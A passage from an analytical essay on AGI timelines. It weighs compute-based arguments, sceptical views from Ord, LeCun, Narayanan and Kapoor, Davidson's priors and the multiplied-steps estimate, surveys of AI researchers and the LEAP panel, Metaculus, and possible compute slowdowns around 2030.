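Erdil also argues that the first AI systems able to do all remote work will need a lot of compute to run. He relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines do well at what people find hard and badly at what people find easy. Evolution has had a very long time to refine perception and movement, but almost none to refine arithmetic. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at compiling a research report. Erdil expects this advantage to disappear on the last tasks that AI learns, so replacing remote workers would take at least as much compute as their brains use.

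If each human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, the world's eight billion brains together perform about 8 × 10^24. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips had a combined capacity of 4 × 10^21, or 1/2,000 of that. Erdil calculated that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the capacity of all human brains.

The world's AI compute may match every human brain on Earth much sooner. Wiblin estimates that it grows 3x a year, and at that rate the necessary 2,000-fold increase would take until the end of 2031. If growth fell to 1.5x a year from 2027, it would take until 2040. The argument also requires less compute than this, since most people don't work remotely. The case for a late date therefore depends on an early and severe slowdown in chip supply.

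The evidence on cost has also gone against Erdil so far. He expected AI to become slower and more expensive as it took on longer, more independent work. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research in which AI kept completing METR's tasks for about 3% of the cost of paying a person, even as the tasks grew longer. Those are software tasks, where AI has its greatest advantage. Erdil also saw no reason for revenue per chip to rise much before broad automation, and thought it might fall by 2030. But the price of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, even though many better chips had come out.

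### Research after the coding is done

Toby Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, doubts that automating coding will automate AI research. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said that even instantaneous programming might not change the dates much. Programmers usually know what they want a program to do, but researchers often don't know which change to a model's design would overcome a long-standing weakness, and Ord sees little evidence that AI can identify it. If AGI needs several discoveries of that kind, faster coding only helps researchers test them.

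An AI researcher told Wiblin that some tasks that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago now take an afternoon, largely because of shared software. Those tasks had become hundreds of times faster, but the field as a whole had only progressed at its usual pace. Erdil thinks experiments are another obstacle to faster progress, because they need compute as well as researchers. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

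The best reply is that AI research may consist mostly of trying many small changes and keeping those that work, which AI could do on a huge scale. Ord accepts that this is possible. Anthropic has published some evidence on how well its models choose research directions. Claude Mythos would have suggested a better direction in 64% of cases where Anthropic's researchers believed they had taken a wrong turn, but in only 20% of cases where they believed they had chosen well. AI systems judged which direction was better, so the figures are uncertain, but they suggest the model is useful for catching mistakes and still well behind good researchers at their best.

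METR's October assessment of Anthropic is harder to reconcile with Ord's view. The AI Futures forecasters concluded from the assessment that AI is already speeding up overall progress by 1.7x. If so, twelve years of progress at the old pace would take about seven. A forecast on Redwood Research's blog of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 has also risen, from about 15% to just under 30%, though that still leaves a more than 70% chance that it takes longer.

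Ord also points out that nobody knows how many benchmarks AI has yet to pass before AGI. Image recognition benchmarks went from handwritten digits to colour photographs and then to harder tasks. Each time, researchers could predict roughly when AI would master the current benchmark, but not how many more would follow. Ord used to think AGI was about one benchmark away and now wonders whether it could be ten. This is a good argument for a wide distribution and against a confident forecast of any year, whether 2028 or 2045.

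Some abilities may also require experience that an AI can't get in a data centre. Ord compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who would be a poor choice to run Apple because they have not lived through a recession or learned how the company works. Ord guesses that gaining such experience would take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. Thousands of copies could pool what they learn, which should shorten this time, but they would still have to wait for a crisis that happens once a decade. The need for experience would delay AGI only if AGI is defined as matching an experienced employee rather than a good new one.

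### LeCun: language models are the wrong route

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, does not think that larger language models will reach human-level intelligence. He argues that a model that produces text one piece at a time can go wrong at every step. If each step has a probability e of an error from which the model can't recover, the chance of getting through n steps is

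P(no fatal error) = (1 − e)^n.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step, it completes a thousand steps without error 37% of the time and ten thousand steps almost never. LeCun also thinks that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the largest language models get from text. He favours systems that learn an internal model of the world, predict the results of their actions and use those predictions to plan.

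The formula is correct, but the error rate e can fall. A model reaches a 50% failure rate after about 0.69/e steps, so halving e doubles the length of task it can complete. Models have also learned to notice and correct some of their mistakes, so fewer errors are fatal. Forecasts lengthened in the second half of 2025, as Wiblin recounted in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, and commentators argued that useful agents would need world models or the ability to keep learning on the job. A few months later, programmers were giving whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin could find no progress on either of the supposed obstacles and attributed the improvement to more data, compute and reinforcement learning. LeCun's argument about the physical world applies more to plumbing than to remote work.

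In October 2024, LeCun said human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer, which does not directly imply the 2040s either. If AGI requires an approach that nobody has found, the date depends mainly on when someone finds it. If there is a 5% chance of finding it each year from 2027, and developing it takes another five years, the median is about 2045 and the tenth percentile about 2034. A 10% yearly chance brings the median forward to about 2038. We can't determine from trends in compute or task length which yearly chance is closer to the truth.

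### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. This is mostly a claim about adoption, so it could be true even if AGI arrived in 2030. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work around it. Hospitals and other organisations where mistakes are dangerous have good reason to adopt AI slowly.

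Some of their claims do concern capability. They think benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real jobs, and that developers can overcome some weaknesses only by learning from AI's use in organisations. If so, slow adoption delays capability too. They also believe people are already close to the best possible performance at tasks such as forecasting political events, which would limit how far AI could surpass them. Such a limit is a reason to doubt dramatic predictions about superintelligence, but it would not delay AI that matches people.

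GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from 44 professions, illustrates the gap between benchmarks and jobs. In September 2025 the best models outperformed experienced professionals about 40% of the time. Wiblin reports that by mid-2026 graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the later graders were AI systems. If doing such tasks were the same as doing the jobs, most of those professions would now be fully automatable. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls this way of anticipating automation fundamentally flawed, despite the care that went into GDPval.

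The growth in AI revenue is evidence against decades of slow adoption, since businesses are buying AI much faster than factories bought electric motors. But a business can spend a lot on AI without handing any complete job over to it, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about when work will change.

### Counting the failures so far

In 2021, two years before his compute model, Tom Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI who knew how long people had been trying to build it, and how hard, but nothing about how close they were. His semi-informative priors method treats each year since the field began in 1956 as a failed trial. If f is the chance of success that seemed reasonable before the first trial, the chance on the next trial after n failures is

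p = 1 / (1/f + n).

With f at 1/2, this is the rule of succession that Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. That would have meant a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, so Davidson looked at other ambitious research goals and chose a central value of 1/300. After 70 failures, the chance for next year is 1/370, or 0.27%. The chance of at least one success in the next m years is

P = m / (1/f + n + m − 1).

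For the 14 years to the end of 2040, that gives 14/383, or 3.7%. A more optimistic f of 1/100 gives 7.7%.

Treating each calendar year as one trial doesn't account for the enormous growth in effort, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in research or compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by roughly 20 orders of magnitude since the 1950s, which is about 4,600 increases of 1%. Ten more years of growth at 4.1x a year would add about 1,400. With f still at 1/300, the formula gives a 22% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, compared with 2.6% if each year is a trial. Davidson weighed several definitions and arrived at about 8% by 2036.

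The method is designed to leave out everything researchers have learned about how close AGI is. It counts a year in which AI writes most of a company's code as the same kind of failure as a year in which AI could barely play draughts. Davidson meant the result as a starting point, to be combined with other evidence. Suppose today's AI capabilities are 20 times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is further off. Multiplying the odds by 20 raises a probability of 2.6% to 35% and one of 22% to 85%. Someone can defend a late date by arguing that the factor is much smaller than 20, but they need evidence beyond the long record of failure.

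### Multiplying the steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders set a demanding threshold. AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than it costs to employ people, and there must be enough chips and robots to do it at scale. They listed ten things that would all have to happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

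| Step, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new work faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| Caution or trouble caused by AI does not delay it | 90% |
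| War does not prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depression does not prevent it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to 1.1%, and the risk of disruption reduces that to 0.4%. AGI defined by cognitive work may not require robots or the expansion of chips and power. Dropping those two steps raises the final estimate to about 1.4%.

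Multiplying the steps' probabilities is valid only if each estimate takes full account of the earlier successes, which is hard to do. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast, giving each of five steps a 90% chance of success, or slow, giving each a 10% chance. Viewed separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 3%. The true chance that all five succeed is almost 30%, because success at one step is strong evidence that progress is fast. A forecaster who conditioned correctly would give 50% to the first step, 82% to the second and about 90% to each of the others.

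Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied to critics that their estimates were conditional in this way, but the numbers make that hard to believe. If researchers had found the algorithms for AGI, and AI could learn faster than people, then AI could help design better chips and more efficient software, so a 16% chance of affordable running costs seems very low. Progress on one step can also make up for a shortfall in another, as when much better algorithms reduce the need for chips and power, but multiplying the probabilities assumes that any shortfall prevents AGI. And if the 60% for algorithms already allows for wars and regulation that slow research, multiplying by the later estimates counts those risks again.

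There is now some evidence on the step that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered least likely. AI costs about 3% as much as a person on the software tasks it can complete, far below the limit they thought it would probably exceed. But this doesn't show what AI would cost on work it still can't do. They also had a fair point that requiring many steps is demanding. Ten steps must average about 79% each to give even a 10% chance overall, and 93% each to give a 50% chance. But conditional probabilities that high are quite plausible for the later steps, because AI would already have overcome most of the possible obstacles by then.

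## What surveys and forecasting panels say

Each forecast described so far leaves something out. Compute models largely omit regulation, and trends in task length are measured mostly on software tasks. Surveying many informed people can fill some of these gaps, since a roboticist or an expert on chip supply may know of obstacles that no single model includes. They can also draw on evidence that is hard to model, such as how often their own AI agents get stuck. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected 1.7 million words of panelists' reasoning along with their numerical forecasts.

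Averaging many forecasts cancels individual mistakes, provided that people make different ones. If each person's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then the error in the average of N forecasts has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

AI researchers read the same papers and use the same models, so their errors are probably correlated. If their errors were uncorrelated, averaging 1,600 forecasts would reduce the typical error to 2.5% of a single forecast's. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging would reduce it only to 55%, and 50 forecasts would do almost as well. A large survey can therefore measure precisely what researchers think and still be far off about when AGI will arrive.

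### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, using nearly identical questions. It writes to every author it can reach from a set of leading conferences and journals. Its best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks other respondents when machines will be able to take over every occupation.

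| Survey carried out | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The estimated wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 45 years in 2016, 36.6 years in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and 18 years in the latest round. The largest drop came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts also surveyed researchers from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, so the two samples are not strictly comparable.

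AI Impacts published the latest round only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The answers were 21 months old by then, so the 2042 date reflects what published researchers thought at the end of 2024, before most of the progress that led other forecasters to shorten their timelines in 2026.

The tenth percentiles are much earlier than the medians. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, gives a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years, or by 2025. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast gave 10% by 2027, twenty years before the median. A forecast of 10% by 2035 and 50% by 2040 has a gap of only five years, which implies far more certainty about the date than the researchers had as a group.

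### How thousands of answers become one date

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half the respondents name the years by which they give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half give the probability that HLMI arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three points on a probability curve, and nobody in these surveys draws the full curve.

AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. It then averages the probabilities from all the curves for each future year. The published median is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which need not be close to any respondent's own estimate.

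Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter. The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly. Some individual gamma fits were terrible, though, because a gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers and usually can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

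The method of averaging matters more. Among people asked about HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 10% but the mean was 18%, because a minority gave very high probabilities. Averaging probabilities therefore gives a higher chance of early arrival than most respondents did. The average also changes little when a doubtful respondent becomes more doubtful. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%, and it falls only to 5.05% if the second person says 0.1% instead. Averaging the log odds would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski couldn't use that method on the real data because many people had answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer determines the result.

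He preferred the median probability for each year, though he had very low confidence that it was an improvement. I would not read much into a survey's tenth percentile without knowing which method produced it.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two versions of the HLMI question should give the same forecast, but they don't. These were the median answers in 2023:

| Chance of HLMI | When asked to name a year | When asked for a probability |
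|---|---|---|
| 10% | in 5 years | in 10 years |
| 30% | | in 20 years |
| 50% | in 20 years | in 40 years |
| 90% | in 50 years | |

Respondents asked to name a year put the 50% date around 2043, while those asked for probabilities put it around 2063. The published estimate of 2047 combines both sets of answers. The same gap appears for ordinary jobs. Respondents asked for the chance that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked instead for the year in which that chance reaches 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

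Nobody has established why the two wordings produce different answers. Asking for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving may suggest to respondents that it will arrive. Asking for the chance that it arrives within ten years makes it easy to answer zero, as at least 15% of respondents did. The wording moves the median by twenty years, four times as much as the change between the last two surveys. The trend across surveys is more trustworthy than any single date because AI Impacts has used both wordings in every survey.

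### Why all occupations take until 2098

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, with 50% dates in the latest survey of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

The questions do differ. When AI Impacts asks about HLMI, but not when it asks about all occupations, it tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, it asks about several specific ones, such as surgeon and truck driver. Respondents may then think of the hardest job they can imagine, whereas the more abstract "every task" may make them think of general progress. Among respondents who gave probabilities in 2023, the median estimate was only a 10% chance that machines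 could do every occupation within 50 years.

Opinion on occupations is also sharply divided. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, so hardly anyone's view is close to the combined probability of around 50%.

He treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and weights them equally. On the 2023 data, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. He combines the two questions because he thinks people otherwise pick the answer they like. He found seven academic articles that cited either result, and six of them gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks.

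Weighting the two answers equally is reasonable when we don't know which to believe, but it is still arbitrary. If respondents misunderstood one of the questions, the combined estimate includes their mistake. Both questions also cover physical work, so they require more than AGI defined as the ability to do nearly all cognitive work. A researcher who expects robots to lag should give an earlier date for AGI than for either question.

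### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP repeatedly surveys the same people, including AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry staff and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports what they said about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

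The institute's definition requires a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It can cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, which is a looser condition than the one for HLMI, which must be cheaper than people.

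The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 if it happens.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. To put it back, one multiplies:

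P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, if before 2100).

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, the overall median is about 2057. This is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The early tail changes much less. If the 20% by 2039 builds up evenly from 2026, the overall forecast reaches 10% in about 2032 or 2033. The disputed forecast reaches 10% slightly later, in 2035, even though its median is 17 years earlier.

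This median is later than the 2042 median for HLMI, which is surprising. LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person, and its panellists answered after another 16 months of rapid progress. Both differences should have led to an earlier date if the two groups thought alike. LEAP's requirement that AI beat top professionals in every desk job may have made the task seem harder. The two organisations also asked different people and combined their answers differently. Survey dates evidently depend on these choices about as much as on the threshold for AGI.

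The panel also rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10, compared with roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. Part of the difference arises because the first figure is an average and the second is a median. Some experts may also think AI could remake society while falling short of the best professionals in a few occupations.

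Opinions had shifted little since the panel first answered this question in 2025. Among the 264 panelists who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.2 levels for experts and 0.4 for superforecasters. The panel's near-term forecasts already look cautious. Its median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a reading of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

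### Forecasting AI or forecasting the panel

LEAP's AGI question is about what panellists will agree on, which is slightly different from when AGI will arrive. The institute misreported an earlier LEAP question of the same kind. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030, but it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

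The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far apart the answers can be. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

Asking for a share of the panel also complicates the question. If 90% of panellists would say "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second, the best single guess is 36% if the institute's penalty grows with the square of the error, and 20% if it grows in proportion to the error. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures.

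Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected that even the slow scenario had robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, which Bouchard thought very unlikely. If even the slowest option assumes fast progress, respondents may take it as a hint about what to expect.

The institute corrected the wording of its report. It defended asking about the panel by arguing that people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast progress was, but they can count the panel's votes and score each forecast. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that even someone who would call any progress rapid can usefully predict what their peers will say. He also said that several other pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. titotal accepted much of this but wanted the institute to also ask people directly what they expect. That seems right, since the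 two questions serve different purposes and most readers want the direct one answered.

The 2026 AGI question is better because panellists give a probability and a year instead of a share of the panel. Their answers still include any delay in recognising AGI. A panellist who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks most colleagues will take five years to recognise it should answer 2050.

Such a delay is plausible, because researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22% said it does, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. Another 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. The poll defined AGI as roughly matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower threshold than LEAP's. But 52% also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough,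 so at least 18% must hold that view while also believing that AGI already exists or will within five years. Either they expect the breakthrough very soon or they answered loosely, and the percentages are rough with only 103 respondents.

### Metaculus and the laboratory leaders

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and update them at any time. Its AGI dates moved both earlier and later during 2025 and 2026. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for "weakly general AI". The general system must have some physical skill, including the ability to assemble a model car, so its date is not purely a forecast about cognitive work. The weakly general system must pass a few specific tests, such as a school exam and an old video game, and it could pass them all without being able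 to do most jobs.

These dates are typical of forecasts that people can revise continuously. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review of the field, found that prediction markets and compute models centred on the 2030s, while surveys of researchers gave later dates. Some of that difference is due to older survey data, because the review had to rely on the 2023 survey.

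The leaders of AI companies expect AGI sooner. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected it in 2028 or 2029. A month later his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at better than even. By this he means an AI agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task people can typically do, which is far easier than beating a 90th-percentile professional in every desk job. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP's 2025 forecasts fell far short of what laboratory leaders predicted.

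### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Unlike most survey respondents, laboratory leaders see unreleased models and know their companies' plans. They also have an interest in forecasting early dates, which help attract investors and staff. That is a reason to discount their forecasts, but it doesn't fully explain them. Around 2010, when DeepMind was a start-up and AGI was an unfashionable subject, Legg's forecast already had a mean of 2028. His consistency makes a commercial motive less likely, but it also means that his current date isn't an independent reading of the latest evidence. Hassabis and Legg have worked together for over 15 years, so their forecasts aren't independent of each other either.

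The AI Impacts surveys have the opposite gap. AI Impacts thinks they probably under-represent staff at frontier companies, which publish less and less at the conferences it draws its list from. Suppose that these researchers would give an average 50% chance of HLMI by 2030, and everyone else 15%. If their share of the sample rose from zero to 15%, the combined probability would rise from 15% to about 20%. Their absence could matter for the early tail, but it can't explain most of the difference between researchers' forecasts and those of laboratory leaders.

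A low response rate could be a more serious problem. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Katja Grace, 2024) summarised the 2023 results, and one reader objected that only 15% of those invited had replied and that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. Grace, who leads the surveys, answered such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her invitations mention only "the future of AI progress", respondents receive $50, and 95% of those who answer the first question reach the end. Large surveys of specialists often have response rates of around 10%, and a comparable survey of AI researchers got 4%.

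Her strongest check is that people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the result about risk. It is weaker evidence about dates, because someone could expect AGI soon without worrying about it. There is weak evidence that uneven response rates made the survey's dates later, because researchers with first degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier.

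Knowing about AI doesn't reliably push people towards early or late dates. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019) describes a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which people who had read an online article about a poker program gave a median of 2039, much earlier than the experts' median. It also describes another survey in which the overall median was 2040 and the groups that specialised in AGI gave the earliest dates. People specialise in AGI partly because they think it is feasible, so their early dates may reflect that choice as well as what they have learned.

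Superforecasters have less at stake professionally, but their record of accuracy comes from short-range questions. Those in the 2022 XPT tournament gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. LEAP's superforecasters now give about a 40% chance that their panel will agree by 2047 that it exists. Bostrom and the panel may apply different standards, but the increase is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups of forecasters it compared had moved to earlier dates in recent years. It considered none of them especially reliable and concluded that their forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

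## Whether progress slows around 2030

If effective compute keeps growing at its recent rate of about 10.7x a year, developers will pass most of Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement by 2035. If money and chips run short around 2029 and nothing makes up for the shortage, much of the probability of AGI before 2035 moves to the late 2030s and the 2040s. The AI Futures forecasters, who expect AGI early, also assume spending will slow. They think AI will be doing enough of the research by then to keep progress going.

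### Money, chips and power

Part of the recent growth in AI computing capacity came from factories that already made graphics chips. Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, they made close to 100 million a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making chips for AI. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a lower estimate from Epoch AI of 3.3x a year, which implies less than 200-fold growth over the same period.

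If AI already takes a quarter of the output of the most advanced chip factories, switching the rest over would multiply the supply of AI chips by four, little more than a year's growth at 3.3x a year. After that, growth has to come from better chips and new factories. Factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build, so the compute available in 2028 depends largely on what companies order in 2026 and 2027.

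Money is also getting tighter. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies would overtake their operating cash flow by the end of the year. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. If capital spending and cash flow started equal and grew 70% and 20% a year respectively, the annual shortfall after three years would be more than three times the initial cash flow. Investors may cover it if AI revenue keeps growing fast, but they can change their minds quickly. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, mentions a sharp market fall in November 2026, which is too recent to have affected construction much.

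The size of the economy also limits spending on compute. Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest economy's output, or about $300 billion today. If the largest run cost $3 billion in 2026 and spending kept growing 2.5x a year, it would reach her cap in 2031. But most research compute is used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. At that ratio, a developer with a $300 billion run would spend $3 trillion on research compute in total, a tenth of American output. If the 1% cap applies to all research compute, developers would reach it in 2028 or 2029.

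Local opposition adds to the difficulty. American developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of it.

Better AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips, so the slowdown could come later than these calculations suggest. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks energy or chip shortages are unlikely to stall progress, because its measurements show no flattening so far. That is weak evidence about 2030, since flattening would be unexpected while compute is still growing quickly.

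### When a compute slowdown counts twice

Researchers use compute to test new algorithms as well as to train finished models. If algorithmic progress depends on those tests, a shortage of compute slows both algorithmic progress and model training.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this would do to METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, and improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Once growth has settled down,

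g(horizon) = γ × [g(training) + (λ/β) × g(experiments)].

Each g is a growth rate on a logarithmic scale. γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, λ how strongly algorithmic progress responds to experiments, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If a developer splits its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, halving the growth rate of compute halves both terms in the brackets, so the horizon grows half as fast.

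They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. In this scenario, AI reaches a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than in a simple extrapolation. The delay is longer at 80% because AI has further to go when the slowdown begins.

These dates start from the old trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months. In METR's latest results, the best models have a horizon of about one working week, and horizons double every 3.6 months. A one-month horizon is two doublings away, so on that trend AI would reach it in mid-2027, before the slowdown starts. A slowdown in 2028 could still delay harder milestones, such as reliable work outside software.

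Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but were trained with nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. This supports treating γ as constant, but it doesn't test the assumption that produces the double effect, which is that experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress.

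The acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025 counts against strict proportionality. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. The model is consistent with this only if compute for experiments surged instead.

Algorithmic progress may depend on compute in another way, because some improvements only work at scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found gains of 1.5x a year for small models and 2.5x at the frontier. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula

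capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T. After that, even a brilliant discovery has no effect until developers have more compute to use it with.

The next table shows how much the double effect matters. It uses the earlier example, in which AGI requires 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and adds a requirement of 10^38, Cotra's median for a long-horizon network. It assumes that growth continues at the measured rates until the end of 2028, and that physical compute then grows more slowly. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.9x a year is half as fast as 3.6x, and 1.5x is about a third as fast.

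| Yearly growth in physical compute from 2029 | 10^35 FLOP, algorithms still improve 3x | 10^35 FLOP, algorithms slow in proportion | 10^38 FLOP, algorithms still improve 3x | 10^38 FLOP, algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6x | 2032 | 2032 | 2035 | 2035 |
| 1.9x | 2033 | 2034 | 2037 | 2040 |
| 1.5x | 2033 | 2037 | 2038 | 2047 |

With the lower requirement, only a severe slowdown that also affects algorithms pushes the date past 2035. Dates in the 2040s require both such a slowdown and a high requirement. So someone who expects compute growth to slow around 2029 can still expect AGI in the early 2030s, if they think developers will have met most of the requirement by then.

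### How automated research could make up the difference

AI has now reached about the level at which METR expected it to start offsetting compute limits. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors asked how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It happens when the gain around the loop, G, is more than 1:

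G = (return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency).

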